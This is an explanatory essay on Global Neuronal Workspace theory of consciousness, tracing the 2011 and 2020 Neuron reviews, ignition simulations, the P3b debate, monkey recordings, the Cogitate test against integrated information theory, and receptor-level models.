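# Global Neuronal Workspace theory in the 2011 and 2020 Neuron reviews

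## What is the global neuronal workspace, and what does the 2011 review say about it?

Global neuronal workspace (GNW) theory is a neuroscientific account of how information in the brain becomes conscious. According to the theory, most of the brain's work is done unconsciously by specialised circuits that recognise faces, parse speech or plan movements. Information becomes conscious when a brain-wide network of neurons amplifies it, sustains it and makes it available to many of these circuits at once. Stanislas Dehaene, a cognitive neuroscientist, and Jean-Pierre Changeux, a neurobiologist, have developed the theory in Paris since 1998 and restated it in two long reviews in the journal *Neuron*. Dehaene and Changeux (2011) wrote the first, *Experimental and Theoretical Approaches to Conscious Processing*. Mashour, Roelfsema, Changeux and Dehaene (2020) wrote the second, *Conscious Processing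 and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis*.

The theory separates two uses of the word "conscious." A doctor who reports that a patient is still conscious is describing the patient's level of wakefulness, on a scale that runs almost continuously from coma and deep sleep to full alertness. A driver who says she was not conscious of a red light was awake, but the light did not enter her experience. This second use concerns the contents of consciousness, meaning what a person experiences at a given moment. The 2011 review is mainly about contents, specifically conscious access, the step by which a piece of information becomes reportable and usable by many mental processes.

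Reports are therefore the main evidence, so it matters how far we can trust them. An older tradition in psychology counted a stimulus as unconscious only if people did no better than chance when asked about it. Dehaene and Changeux consider this too strict, because people often do better than chance while sincerely denying that they saw anything. They prefer to ask subjects directly what they saw, but note that the two methods often give similar results. In one masking experiment, the thresholds from the two methods were almost identical across subjects (r² = 0.96).

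To isolate access, experimenters look for two conditions that differ as little as possible except in what the subject reports. They can make a stimulus go unseen in two main ways. A subliminal stimulus is too weak for anyone to see, even with full attention. Masking is the usual method: people can read a word flashed for 33 milliseconds on its own, but not when geometrical shapes come just before and after it. A preconscious stimulus is strong enough to see, but people miss it because their attention is elsewhere. In the attentional blink, a subject who has just noticed one target fails to notice a second that follows within a few hundred milliseconds.

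Unseen stimuli can still affect behaviour. A masked word speeds up the response to the same word a moment later, even if one is in capitals and the other in lower case, so the brain must have recognised the word and not just its shape. But these effects usually fade within about half a second, and they weaken at later stages of processing. For example, a subliminal number can enter one arithmetical operation but not a series of two. A theory of conscious access has to explain both what unconscious processing can do and what it can't.

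The theory also has to distinguish conscious access from attention. Attention can select and amplify stimuli even when they stay invisible. In a crowded scene, it determines which item could gain access, so Dehaene and Changeux describe it as a gateway.

### From Baars's theatre to a network of neurons

The workspace began as a psychological idea in 1988, when Bernard Baars proposed that the mind consists of many specialised processors running in parallel, plus one shared space of small capacity. As Dehaene (2026) summarises the proposal in a lecture course at the Collège de France, at any moment a single coalition of processors sends its output to the workspace, which passes it on to all the other processors. Baars (1997), in *Global Workspace Theory*, described consciousness as a bright spot in a theatre.

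Theatre metaphors for consciousness have a well-known weakness. If consciousness is a stage, someone has to watch it, and that spectator's own consciousness then needs explaining. Baars avoided this regress by making the audience consist only of unconscious processors, which receive what is on the stage and act on it.

Baars suggested that the workspace might lie in the reticular formation of the brainstem and in the parts of the thalamus that project widely to the cortex. Mashour and colleagues object that this confuses the level of consciousness (how awake someone is), which the reticular formation controls, with its content (what they are aware of).

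Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998), in *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks*, placed the workspace in the cortex. They asked why subtracting 9 from 37 takes concentration when seeing a room, which requires far more computation, feels effortless. They argued that vision has dedicated circuits, whereas subtraction requires the brain to combine circuits in a way that no fixed wiring provides. Because anatomists had found no single area to which all the others project, Dehaene and colleagues proposed that the workspace consists of neurons spread across many areas in varying proportions.

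These workspace neurons are large pyramidal cells, mostly in the upper layers of the cortex (layers 2 and 3), with axons long enough to reach distant areas. They are densest in the prefrontal and inferior parietal cortex. They exchange signals with processors for perception, movement, long-term memory, evaluation and attention, and can strengthen or suppress the activity of particular processors through descending connections. Only one pattern of workspace activity can exist at a time.

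The 1998 simulation applied this to the Stroop task, in which a person must name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The network could read words or name plain patches of colour using only its processors. When the rule changed to naming the ink and ignoring the word, the network made a run of errors, and workspace units switched on in changing combinations for about 30 trials. It then settled on a pattern that boosted the colour units and damped the word units. This shows how a workspace could reconfigure fixed circuits, but it provides little evidence about seeing, because every stimulus in the task was visible.

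Three years later, Dehaene and Naccache (2001) turned the model into a general theory of consciousness in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*. They added the philosophical postulate that global availability "is what we subjectively experience as a conscious state". Both *Neuron* reviews repeat that sentence.

### Four ideas and one kind of neuron

By 2011 there were many theories of consciousness, and Dehaene and Changeux argue that most of them share four ideas.

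The first idea on the 2011 review's list is supervision. A familiar chain of perception and action can run without awareness, but starting it, stopping it or reordering its steps seems to require consciousness. The psychologists Michael Posner and Tim Shallice therefore equated conscious information with the information held in an executive system, which they associated with prefrontal cortex.

The modern idea of serial processing comes from Donald Broadbent, who in 1958 described conscious perception as a narrow channel that takes one object at a time. The attentional blink fits this idea well, as does the related psychological refractory period, in which processing of the second of two stimuli is delayed but not lost.

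Another idea is re-entrant loops, in which signals in the cortex run feedforward from sensory areas to higher ones and back again as feedback. Gerald Edelman thought this two-way signaling binds separate features into one percept, and Victor Lamme's recordings from monkeys suggested that the feedforward sweep alone is not enough for conscious vision. Baars contributed the last idea, global sharing.

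A single network of workspace neurons is supposed to provide all of this. Their two-way connections form the loops, so a group of them can keep a representation active after the stimulus has gone. While that group fires, inhibition silences the other workspace neurons, so access is serial. Their long axons broadcast the selected information to processors across the brain, including those that put it into words. The network can also supervise, because its neurons are densest in prefrontal cortex and their descending connections can steer the processors.

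Dehaene and Changeux cite measurements showing that pyramidal neurons in prefrontal cortex can have up to 16 times as many spines, the small knobs that receive incoming signals, as those in primary visual cortex. Prefrontal cells therefore look well suited to gathering input from many sources, which is evidence that the brain could contain a workspace. Testing whether these cells do what the theory requires takes recordings and lesion studies.

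The theories also have less in common than a list of four shared ideas suggests. Lamme accepts the idea of loops, but he thinks loops within the visual areas may be enough for a form of awareness, without a supervisor or global sharing.

### How a stimulus ignites the simulated network

The 2011 review explains access by way of computer simulations first published in 2003 and 2005. Dehaene and Changeux (2005), in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, give the details. The network is small. It has four areas, A to D, in a hierarchy, and each area contains two columns of 120 neurons, one column for each of two possible stimuli. That makes 960 neurons in all. Each follows an equation for its voltage V, which in outline is:

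C dV/dt = −g_leak (V − V_rest) − I_AMPA − I_NMDA − I_GABA − I_SRA − I_input − I_neuromod

The first term on the right pulls the voltage back to its resting value. The others are currents, and by convention those that excite the neuron are negative. I_AMPA carries excitation from the area below and from within the column, I_NMDA carries it from higher areas, and I_GABA carries inhibition. I_SRA is a fatigue current that grows with each spike. I_input is the stimulus, which reaches only the lowest thalamic neurons, and I_neuromod is a vigilance signal that represents the chemicals that keep the brain awake. When V crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. One version of the model adds two more currents that make neurons oscillate on their own.

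A trial begins with a brief pulse of current at the bottom. A wave of firing then climbs from A towards D through the fast AMPA connections, whose effect decays with a time constant of 2.4 milliseconds. The wave's size and duration follow those of the stimulus.

As the wave reaches the higher areas, they begin to excite every area below them. Feedback connections are twice as strong between columns that code for the same stimulus as between columns that do not. These connections use NMDA receptors, with a decay constant of 40 milliseconds, so their effect outlasts the wave that triggered them. The strict separation of roles between the two receptor types was a simplifying assumption. The feedback makes the lower areas fire more strongly, which increases their excitation of the higher areas.

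A very short stimulus triggers too little feedback, and the wave dies out at or before the top of the hierarchy. A slightly longer one triggers enough feedback for the four columns for that stimulus to excite one another into a self-sustaining state, which Dehaene and Changeux call ignition. Mathematically, the threshold between these two outcomes is a bifurcation, a change in the number or stability of the states that a system can settle into. When they disabled the feedback connections, the first wave still climbed the hierarchy, but no stimulus could ignite the network.

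In the simulation, ignition lasted 200 to 300 milliseconds, until the fatigue current overcame the excitation. The duration depended on the strength of the fatigue current, and with that current set to zero the activity continued indefinitely, so the figure is not a finding about the brain.

Only one stimulus can ignite the network at a time, because inhibitory neurons connect five times as strongly to the competing column in their area as to their own. Once the columns for one stimulus ignite, they hold the others below their firing threshold. If a second stimulus arrives then, its feedforward wave starts up the hierarchy but fades. The simulation thus reproduces both ways of missing a stimulus. A subliminal stimulus is too weak to start the loop, while a preconscious one is strong enough but arrives when the network is occupied. The explanation is economical, but the modellers chose the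 strength of the inhibition themselves. The simulation therefore shows that this kind of competition would produce an attentional blink, but not that it occurs in the brain.

The network can also ignite without a stimulus. The activity then usually starts at the top and spreads downwards, and while it lasts it blocks external stimuli. Dehaene and Changeux compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people absorbed in a task or a train of thought overlook something in plain view.

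Background activity also explains why the same stimulus can trigger ignition on one trial but not the next. Dehaene and Changeux simulated 100 trials with an identical 15-millisecond stimulus, close to the threshold. The first burst of firing appeared on most trials. The second burst, which feedback produces, was almost always either strong or absent, and the two sets of trials diverged about 110 milliseconds after the stimulus. The model contained no randomness, so the difference had to come from the state of the network when the stimulus arrived. Ignition was more likely if the first spikes reached the lowest area while its neurons were in the excitable phase of their ongoing oscillation. Of the broad measures they checked, such as the average firing rate before the stimulus, only this phase predicted the outcome, and the statistical evidence for it was modest (p < 0.045).

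Dehaene and Changeux argue that the second phase of the simulation reproduces most of the late, widespread brain signals that accompany reports of seeing. The simulation resembles these signals in their general pattern, since a column of 120 neurons does not analyse an image as a real visual area does.

The larger gap is that the simulation leaves out broadcast. In the theory, information is conscious because many processors can use it, but the simulation has no processors for speech, memory or planning. The winning representation is assumed to travel on to other regions. The simulation does show how a loop of areas can amplify a brief input and hold on to it, but it doesn't test whether holding on to the input makes it available for spoken report or any other use.

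### The 2020 review and the question of experience

In the 2011 review, Dehaene and Changeux deliberately left out the sense of self and the ability to think about one's own thoughts, because they judged that neither yet had a precise enough experimental definition. They also named results that would count against the theory, such as evidence that ignition is a by-product of conscious access and not a cause of it. In the final part, they applied the theory to schizophrenia, anaesthesia and coma.

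Two researchers from other fields joined them for the 2020 review: George Mashour, an anaesthesiologist at the University of Michigan, and Pieter Roelfsema, who studies the visual cortex at the Netherlands Institute for Neuroscience. The review reflects their interests. It covers the level of consciousness as well as its content, and discusses general anaesthesia at much greater length than the 2011 review did, alongside brain injury and sleep. It also adds sections on attention and working memory, and shorter ones on infants and self-consciousness.

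Mashour and colleagues also compare the theory with three rivals. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with information that a system holds as a unified whole, and its supporters look for it mainly at the back of the cortex. In higher-order theories, a mental state becomes conscious when the brain forms a second representation, about the first. In Lamme's recurrent processing theory, feedback within the sensory areas is sufficient for consciousness. Mashour and colleagues concede that existing evidence rarely distinguishes between the four theories. For instance, all four are consistent with the finding that anaesthetics suppress feedback.

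Lamme disagrees with GNW theory partly about what needs explaining. The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes access consciousness, the availability of information for report, memory and action, from phenomenal consciousness, the experience itself. If phenomenal consciousness can occur without access consciousness, a person could experience something that never reaches the workspace. Lamme proposes a mechanism for this, in which local feedback in the sensory cortex produces the experience and wider feedback through the frontal and parietal cortex makes it accessible. On this view, GNW theory explains how people can report and use their experiences, but not why they have them.

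Mashour and colleagues doubt that consciousness involves anything beyond access. They repeat the 2001 postulate that global availability is what we experience as being conscious, and for most of the review they use "conscious access" in place of "consciousness". They distinguish access from reporting, because information can be available to someone who never mentions it. They say Lamme's proposal remains untested because nobody has a method for producing experience without access.

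The reply has force, but Lamme's view also predicts the absence of clear cases, because a person couldn't report an experience that never reached the workspace. Mashour and colleagues also make the opposing position look stranger than it is by defining phenomenal consciousness as pure experience with no further information processing. Lamme ties experience firmly to processing in the visual cortex and denies only that this processing has to be global. The claim that access is all there is to explain therefore remains a postulate, as it was in 2001.

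## How did the account of ignition change by 2020, and has it held up?

Ignition began as something that happened in a simulation. By 2011 researchers had looked for it in real brains, and Dehaene and Changeux concluded that six measurable changes accompany conscious access:

- sudden, all-or-none activation of a network of prefrontal and parietal areas
- all-or-none amplification in the sensory areas at the same time
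- the P3b, a broad positive wave in scalp recordings about 300 to 500 milliseconds after a stimulus
- a late rise in the power of fast oscillations, in the gamma range (above 30 Hz)
- stronger synchrony between distant areas, especially in the beta range (13 to 30 Hz)
- stronger causal influence between distant areas, including from higher areas back to lower ones

Their main example is an experiment by Gaillard and colleagues (2009), who recorded from 176 sites inside the brains of ten patients with epilepsy. The experimenters showed the patients words that were either masked, and so invisible, or unmasked. Visible words produced large voltages after 300 milliseconds, including at the few electrodes in frontal cortex, and increased both gamma power and beta synchrony. The experimenters estimated influence between areas by testing whether the signal at one site helped predict the signal at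 another. This influence rose in both directions, but more from the back of the brain to the front. All four effects occurred between 300 and 500 milliseconds after the word. Visible words changed activity at 68.8% of the sites and invisible words at 24.4%.

That is a wide spread, given that doctors chose the sites for clinical reasons. But the visible and invisible words also had different masks, so part of the gap may come from the display rather than from whether people saw the words.

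### The dispute over the P3b

In 2011, Dehaene and Changeux considered the P3b the most consistent sign of conscious access in scalp recordings. Del Cul and colleagues (2007) flashed a digit for 16 milliseconds and varied the delay before a mask. As the delay grew, early activity rose gradually, but the P3b jumped around the delay at which people began to report the digit. In an attentional blink experiment by Sergent and colleagues (2005), the waves in the first 180 milliseconds were identical for seen and unseen words, but the P3b appeared almost only for seen ones. Lamy and colleagues (2009) compared only trials on which people had located a masked stimulus correctly. The P3b still varied with awareness, so it did not simply reflect a correct answer.

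Other researchers favoured an earlier signal, the visual awareness negativity. This negative wave over the back of the head peaks at roughly 200 to 300 milliseconds and also differs between seen and unseen stimuli. Dehaene and Changeux gave four reasons to doubt that such early differences reflect access. Some experiments do not find them, and they do not always follow people's reports when the mask delay varies. They are small changes in activity that is strong even for unseen stimuli. They also resemble fluctuations that occur before the stimulus appears and predict whether people will see it, and those fluctuations cannot be part of the mechanism of access.

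The argument from fluctuations is stronger against very early differences than against a wave at 250 milliseconds. Dehaene and Changeux also conceded that some experiments may have missed a small signal, and they cited work by Lucia Melloni's group in which the best correlate of seeing moved from the P3b to an earlier wave once people knew what to look for.

By 2020, Mashour and colleagues considered it unclear whether the P3b tracks awareness, later processing, or both. Much of this doubt came from three-phase experiments by Michael Pitts and colleagues. In the first phase, people did a task unrelated to the shapes in the display, and many failed to notice the shapes. The experimenters then asked about the shapes, so in the second phase people knew about them and reported seeing them, although the task was still unrelated. The task concerned the shapes only in the third phase. When people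 saw the shapes but did not need them for the task, the earlier negativity appeared but the P3b did not.

Mashour and colleagues respond that people in the middle phase may not have seen every shape. This is possible, since the experimenters asked about awareness only at the end of a phase. The earlier wave might then indicate that information is accessible, and the P3b that it has been accessed. But if we take a missing P3b as a reason to doubt that someone saw the stimulus, no experiment of this kind could count against the P3b as a sign of access.

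The idea of a sudden late change has held up better than the P3b itself. Sanchez and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to tell perceived from unperceived stimuli in vision, hearing and touch. As expected from broadcast, the pattern they found after 200 milliseconds carried over from one sense to another, and activity in visual areas even indicated whether a person had detected a sound.

Mashour and colleagues revised what "sudden" means. Unseen stimuli can set off a chain of activity that lasts more than a second, so late activity alone is not a sign of consciousness. The 2020 review therefore describes seen and unseen trials as trajectories through the brain's possible states. The trajectories start together and diverge quickly around 200 to 300 milliseconds. On unseen trials the activity fades, while on seen trials it passes through a series of briefly stable states.

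One source of this picture is an experiment by King and colleagues (2016), which Dehaene (2026) describes in the lecture *L’ignition, une signature cérébrale de l’accès à la conscience*. Unseen stimuli went through nearly all the same processing stages as seen ones, but more weakly, and their activity patterns lasted 288 milliseconds rather than 447. Dehaene concludes that an all-or-none separation is true "only in first approximation". This is a retreat from the 2011 list, in which two of the six measures were all-or-none.

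### Where a missed stimulus gets lost

The most detailed evidence in the 2020 review comes from monkeys. Van Vugt and colleagues (2018) recorded neurons in V1 (the first visual area of the cortex), V4 (a middle visual area) and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. On some trials a faint stimulus appeared. The monkeys looked towards its location to report seeing it, or at a fixed spot elsewhere to report seeing nothing. Each trial could therefore end in a hit, a miss, a correct report of no stimulus, or a false alarm (reporting a stimulus that was not there).

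Missed stimuli still activated V1 and V4, sometimes strongly. Signals from the faintest tended to die out between V1 and V4, and signals from stronger ones between V4 and prefrontal cortex. When the monkeys detected a stimulus, prefrontal neurons fired strongly and kept firing, but when they missed it, the response soon decayed. These neurons also ignited on false alarms, when the monkeys reported a stimulus that wasn't there. Prefrontal firing therefore followed the monkeys' reports more closely than it followed the stimulus. But the monkeys reported with eye movements, and frontal neurons also encode decisions and intended actions, so ignition on a false alarm could reflect the decision to answer "yes" rather than an illusory experience.

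Mashour and colleagues use these results to link ignition to signal detection theory, the standard psychological account of how people detect faint stimuli. In that account, each trial produces a noisy internal signal, and the observer answers "yes" if it crosses a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average signals with and without a stimulus, measured in standard deviations of the noise. Mashour and colleagues identify the threshold with the amount of activity that must reach prefrontal cortex to ignite it. Sensitivity then depends on how well the signal travels there. Activity before the stimulus affects the tendency to say "yes", because a higher baseline is closer to the threshold.

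As an example with invented numbers, suppose that the signal is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that it averages 1.5 with a stimulus and 0 without one. If the threshold is 1, the signal exceeds it on 69% of trials with a stimulus (the hit rate) and 16% of trials without one (the false-alarm rate).

| Illustrative case | Mean without stimulus | Mean with stimulus | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
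|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 1.5 | 69% | 16% | 1.5 |
| Baseline raised by 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 84% | 31% | 1.5 |
| Better transmission | 0 | 2.0 | 84% | 16% | 2.0 |

A higher baseline and better transmission produce the same rise in hits, but only a higher baseline adds false alarms. Consistent with this, the monkeys were more likely to give false alarms when neurons in all three areas were firing faster before the trial.

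In signal detection theory, however, observers can adjust the threshold, for example by saying "yes" only when sure. If this is also the threshold for ignition, a more cautious observer would experience less, not just report less. Detection data cannot show whether that happens.

Ignition also requires suitable connections within and between cortical areas. If the excitatory connections between areas are weak, a signal fades at each step, but if they are strong, activity can run out of control. Joglekar and colleagues (2018) studied this problem in a model with connections taken from anatomical tracing in macaques. Their solution, balanced amplification, pairs strong excitation between areas with strong inhibition within each area. An incoming signal rises steeply before local inhibition reduces it, so it can travel far without destabilising the network. In the model, a signal strong enough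 to reach prefrontal cortex set off a late, sudden reverberation that included parietal cortex.

The model by Joglekar and colleagues supports the earlier two-phase simulation, since it uses real anatomy and largely independent assumptions. It still depends on a careful balance between excitation and inhibition. A 2025 model of the macaque cortex also includes receptors.

In van Vugt's experiment, late V1 activity differed only slightly between seen and missed stimuli. The difference was much larger in an earlier experiment by Supèr and colleagues (2001), in which monkeys had to find a square made of lines that ran in a different direction from the lines around it. V1 neurons at first responded the same way to the square and the background. A later response, which probably depends on feedback from higher areas, was stronger for the square, but only when the monkey detected it.

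Mashour and colleagues conclude that feedback to V1 matters for tasks that need fine visual detail and may not matter for others. When it does matter, they say, V1 neurons become part of the workspace. This brings the theory closer to Lamme's recurrent processing theory. The remaining disagreement is whether the feedback loops must also extend to frontal and parietal cortex. The concession is reasonable, but evidence about V1 can now do little to confirm or refute the theory.

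### Ignition without a report

Sergent and colleagues (2021) looked for ignition without asking participants to report anything. They examined how much brain activity varies between trials with the same stimulus. If a fraction p of trials ignite, and activity is higher by D on those trials, this split alone adds p(1 − p)D² to the variance. This added variance is zero if all trials or none ignite, and greatest if half of them do. A bifurcation should therefore produce extra variability near the threshold, whereas a smooth increase should not.

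The experimenters played vowels in noise at different levels. Dehaene reports that variability peaked at around 400 milliseconds and that a model with a bifurcation fitted the data best from about 300 milliseconds. When people listened passively, the P3 wave disappeared, but the variability pattern remained in the same period.

This is strong evidence that ignition is not a by-product of reporting, and it suggests that the theory does not depend on the P3b. In the passive condition, however, nobody knows which vowels the listeners heard, so the evidence linking ignition to experience comes only from the trials with reports.

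### The test against integrated information theory

The Cogitate consortium ran the largest direct test. It brought together supporters of GNW theory and integrated information theory with neutral researchers, who collected and analysed the data. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the predictions and was published before the results were in. Its co-authors included Dehaene from the GNW side and Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi from the integrated information side.

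The two theories differ in their starting points as well as in location. Integrated information theory starts from phi, a mathematical measure of how far a system influences itself as an irreducible whole. Phi is hard to compute for a real brain, so the consortium tested each theory's predictions about anatomy and timing.

Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Of the 256 participants, 120 had functional MRI, 102 had magnetoencephalography (MEG, which records the brain's magnetic fields), and 34 were patients with electrodes inside the brain. They saw clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, in three orientations, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They had to spot two rare targets, such as a particular face and a particular object, so only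 some categories were relevant to the task in each block.

| Question | GNW theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the content? | Predicted in prefrontal cortex. Found for category, but mostly not for orientation or identity. | Predicted mainly at the back of the cortex, with nothing added by prefrontal cortex. Found. |
| How long does it last? | Predicted as a prefrontal burst at onset and another at offset. Found only at onset. | Predicted for as long as the stimulus lasts. Found for category, but not for orientation. |
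| Which areas connect? | Predicted as brief links between prefrontal and category-selective areas. Found only with an exploratory measure. | Predicted as sustained links within the back of the cortex. Found only as brief links. |

Ferrante and colleagues regard the lack of sustained links as the most direct challenge to integrated information theory, although only 12 electrodes were in the earliest visual areas. For GNW theory, the main problems are the lack of a response at offset and the limited content found in prefrontal cortex.

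A classifier using activity from implanted prefrontal electrodes could tell faces from objects with about 70% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. This worked across relevant and irrelevant trials, but only for 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, however long the image stayed up. Accuracy was above 95% with activity from the back of the cortex. Orientation could also be decoded from the back of the cortex, but not from the prefrontal electrodes. In MEG, prefrontal accuracy for orientation was 35%, compared with 33% by chance, and the signal may have leaked from other areas. Participants could clearly see which way a face was turned, so according to GNW theory the workspace should have held that information.

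Dehaene (2026), in *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, replies that these methods are too coarse to pick up fine prefrontal codes. Single-neuron recordings partly support this. Bellet and colleagues (2022) could tell which of 10 to 15 pictures was being shown from the activity of prefrontal neurons in monkeys that were only watching, even when a new picture appeared every 100 milliseconds. Kapoor and colleagues (2022) inferred from monkeys' eye movements which of two competing images they were seeing, and found prefrontal neurons that switched along with perception. So prefrontal cortex can carry detailed visual content without a report, but it is still unknown whether it carries everything a person sees.

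The missing offset response is harder to explain. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when the image appeared, but none showed the predicted pattern of responses at both onset and offset. The same analysis found that pattern at ten electrodes in visual areas, which shows that the method could detect it. A search with looser criteria found only one prefrontal electrode, which responded earlier than predicted.

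Dehaene accepts that this prediction failed but says it was never a core one. In his view, participants were briefly aware of each image and then thought about something else, without noticing when it disappeared. His *Bref historique des recherches sur la conscience* likewise lists among the theory's predictions that access "need not be sustained throughout a long stimulus".

There is independent evidence that conscious access can be delayed after a stimulus. *La temporalité du traitement conscient* (Dehaene, 2026) describes experiments in which people do two tasks in quick succession. The early brain response to the second stimulus occurs on time, but the late positive wave is delayed until the first task is done. People do not notice the delay, and they judge that the second stimulus appeared later than it did. A cue shown after a faint image has disappeared can also make people aware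 of that image.

Lepauvre and colleagues (2026), including Dehaene and Melloni, then applied the two-task method to the Cogitate images. People decided about a sound more slowly when an image appeared, even if the image required no response. The image's disappearance had only a very small effect, which Dehaene attributes to expectation.

Brief access fits the preregistered prediction. The protocol stated that the workspace is active only when the brain updates its model of the world, so GNW's proponents had not predicted continuous activity. But it also stated that the end of a stimulus should cause such an update, "if this offset is consciously detected". The experimenters never asked participants whether they noticed the offset, so a missing offset response does not formally contradict the theory. The agreed criteria had no such exception, however, and counted a missing response as a challenge.

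The explanation also requires people to overlook the disappearance of a large image at the centre of their gaze, hundreds of times. Bored participants may do this, and the two-task results make it more plausible, but those results show only that offsets hardly occupy the bottleneck. If people can notice an offset without ignition, that is a serious problem for the theory. An experiment that asks about offsets, or makes them matter to the task, could settle this, and Dehaene suggests having the object disappear behind a screen.

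Dehaene's stronger objection to the apparent success of integrated information theory is that sustained activity at the back of the cortex may be unrelated to consciousness. Visual neurons respond to a stimulus for as long as it is present, even under anaesthesia, and the study included no unseen stimuli that could have shown whether the sustained activity depends on consciousness. Ferrante and colleagues reply that they wanted to test whether the proposed mechanisms are necessary, and that clearly visible stimuli are suitable for that. They acknowledge the lack of single-neuron data. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) has since set out plans for a similar test in animals.

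### Is prefrontal cortex a cause of conscious access?

Under both rival theories, prefrontal activity can occur during perception, but it is part of processes that follow an experience, such as planning or reporting. Recordings alone cannot rule this out, so settling the question depends on the effects of disrupting prefrontal cortex.

Del Cul and colleagues (2009) tested 15 patients with damage to the left prefrontal cortex. The patients needed a longer delay between a digit and the mask to see the digit, and the effect was larger when the damage extended further into the anterior prefrontal cortex. Yet on trials where they saw nothing, they guessed as well as healthy people did. Even when the two groups were equally accurate overall, the patients reported seeing less. Rounis and colleagues (2010) similarly found that magnetic stimulation of the prefrontal cortex in healthy people reduced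 how visible stimuli seemed without affecting performance.

Prefrontal damage raises the threshold for seeing but does not abolish sight. Dehaene and Changeux cautioned that the damage might act through another structure, such as the thalamus, or weaken attention. Mashour and colleagues argue that a local injury should not remove consciousness from such a distributed network. That is consistent with the theory, but the findings would also fit if the prefrontal cortex helped perception without being necessary for it.

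Manita and colleagues (2015) found more direct evidence in mice. They used light to silence feedback from the secondary motor cortex, a frontal area, to the cortex for touch. The late amplification in the touch area weakened, and the mice stopped using touch to guide their behaviour. Mashour and colleagues rightly count this as evidence that feedback causes perception, but it concerns one pathway from a motor area and provides little evidence about a prefrontal workspace.

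In 2011, Dehaene and Changeux described a more demanding test, which was whether stimulating prefrontal cortex could change what a subject perceives and not just how easily they perceive it. They knew of no such experiment then, and none of the causal studies in the 2020 review is one.

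## What do receptors, neuromodulators and the thalamus do in the theory?

Drugs and electrical stimulation offer further ways to interfere with the workspace, and they bear on two questions. The first is which receptors shape a single ignition, either by carrying a signal up the cortical hierarchy or by keeping the activity going. The second is what makes ignition possible, since according to the theory even a strong stimulus cannot ignite the workspace of a deeply anaesthetised person. The 2020 review adds a little evidence on the first question and a great deal on the second.

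### Fast and slow receptors

In the early simulations, feedforward signals use fast AMPA receptors and feedback uses slower NMDA receptors. In 2011, Dehaene and Changeux called this division "highly simplified", because real glutamate synapses contain both receptors in varying proportions. They still thought it plausible that NMDA receptors contribute mainly to late feedback. They cited evidence that NMDA blockers leave early responses in the auditory cortex intact but disrupt the mismatch negativity, a later wave that follows an unexpected sound. This finding supports the claim about timing but provides little evidence about consciousness, because the mismatch negativity also occurs in patients in a coma.

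The 2020 review by Mashour and colleagues cites more direct evidence from macaque V1, where Self and colleagues (2012) found that the first feedforward response depended mostly on AMPA receptors and the later effects of feedback mostly on NMDA receptors. This supports the assumption for one area, but Mashour and colleagues think V1 takes part in the workspace only in some tasks.

Ketamine blocks NMDA receptors, so Mashour and colleagues suggest in the 2020 review that it may selectively weaken ignition and mimic the perceptual problems of schizophrenia. Most of the evidence on schizophrenia was already available in 2011, when Dehaene and Changeux reported that patients have a higher threshold for seeing masked stimuli but normal subliminal processing. Patients' P3b is also late and small, even in a first episode. Weak feedback would produce this pattern, since the first wave of activity would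 be normal but would lead to ignition less often.

Other faults would also raise the threshold for conscious perception while leaving subliminal processing normal. People in the earliest stage of multiple sclerosis show this pattern, and their disease damages the white matter that connects distant brain areas. White matter is also reduced in several brain regions in schizophrenia. A raised threshold therefore suggests poor communication between distant areas, but it does not show that a particular receptor is responsible.

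In a severe form of encephalitis, antibodies attack NMDA receptors. Patients first develop psychotic symptoms and then lose consciousness, which Mashour and colleagues take as a sign that NMDA-based feedback causes conscious perception. But the antibodies also attack receptors outside feedback connections. *Recovery from disorders of consciousness* (Achilli, Cautru and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the disease weakens inhibitory neurons in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex, and that a drug that strengthens inhibition can reverse this. So patients may lose consciousness partly because inhibition in their brains is weakened.

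### A model built on the macaque cortex

Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues, including Dehaene, give the most detailed account of the receptors in *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access* (2025). They simulated 40 areas of the macaque cortex, with connections from anatomical tracing, and delivered a 50-millisecond pulse of current to V1.

To explain what happens next, they reduced the model to a single area with one excitatory and one inhibitory population. The main variable is S, the fraction of NMDA channels that are open:

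dS/dt = −S/τ + (1 − S) γ r

Here r is the firing rate of the excitatory neurons, γ is a constant, and τ sets how quickly open channels close. The first term describes channels closing, and the second describes them opening. In the full model, Klatzmann and colleagues set τ to 60 milliseconds for NMDA receptors and 2 milliseconds for AMPA receptors. Ten milliseconds after firing stops, about 85% of the NMDA channels that were open are still open, compared with less than 1% of the AMPA channels.

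The excitatory neurons also excite one another, so r depends on S. As a result, the area can rest at two levels, with S near 0 or near 0.5. An unstable balance point lies between them, at about 0.2. S falls towards 0 if it is slightly below this point and climbs towards 0.5 if it is slightly above.

While the stimulus is on, its extra current removes both the low state and the balance point, so S can only climb. When the current stops, both return, and the outcome depends on how far S has climbed. The values in the table for the end of the stimulus are invented.

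| Stage | Where the area can settle | S on a hit | S on a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the stimulus | Near 0 or near 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| End of the stimulus | Only at a high level | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Afterwards | Near 0 or near 0.5 | Climbs to 0.5 | Falls to 0 |

The two trials have the same stimulus and differ only in random noise, which makes S climb faster on one than on the other. A stronger stimulus speeds up the climb and so produces more hits.

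The full model behaves in much the same way. V1 activity follows stimulus strength and soon returns to baseline on both hits and misses, while prefrontal and parietal areas end up either highly active or almost silent. Klatzmann and colleagues tuned the model to give one prefrontal area two stable states. About 17 areas turned out to have them, because of the anatomy, not the tuning.

Once ignited, these areas stay active until the trial ends or the vigilance signal is withdrawn. This sustained activity suits a task in which a monkey must remember what it saw until it can respond, but it fits less well with the Cogitate recordings, in which prefrontal cortex carried information about an image only briefly.

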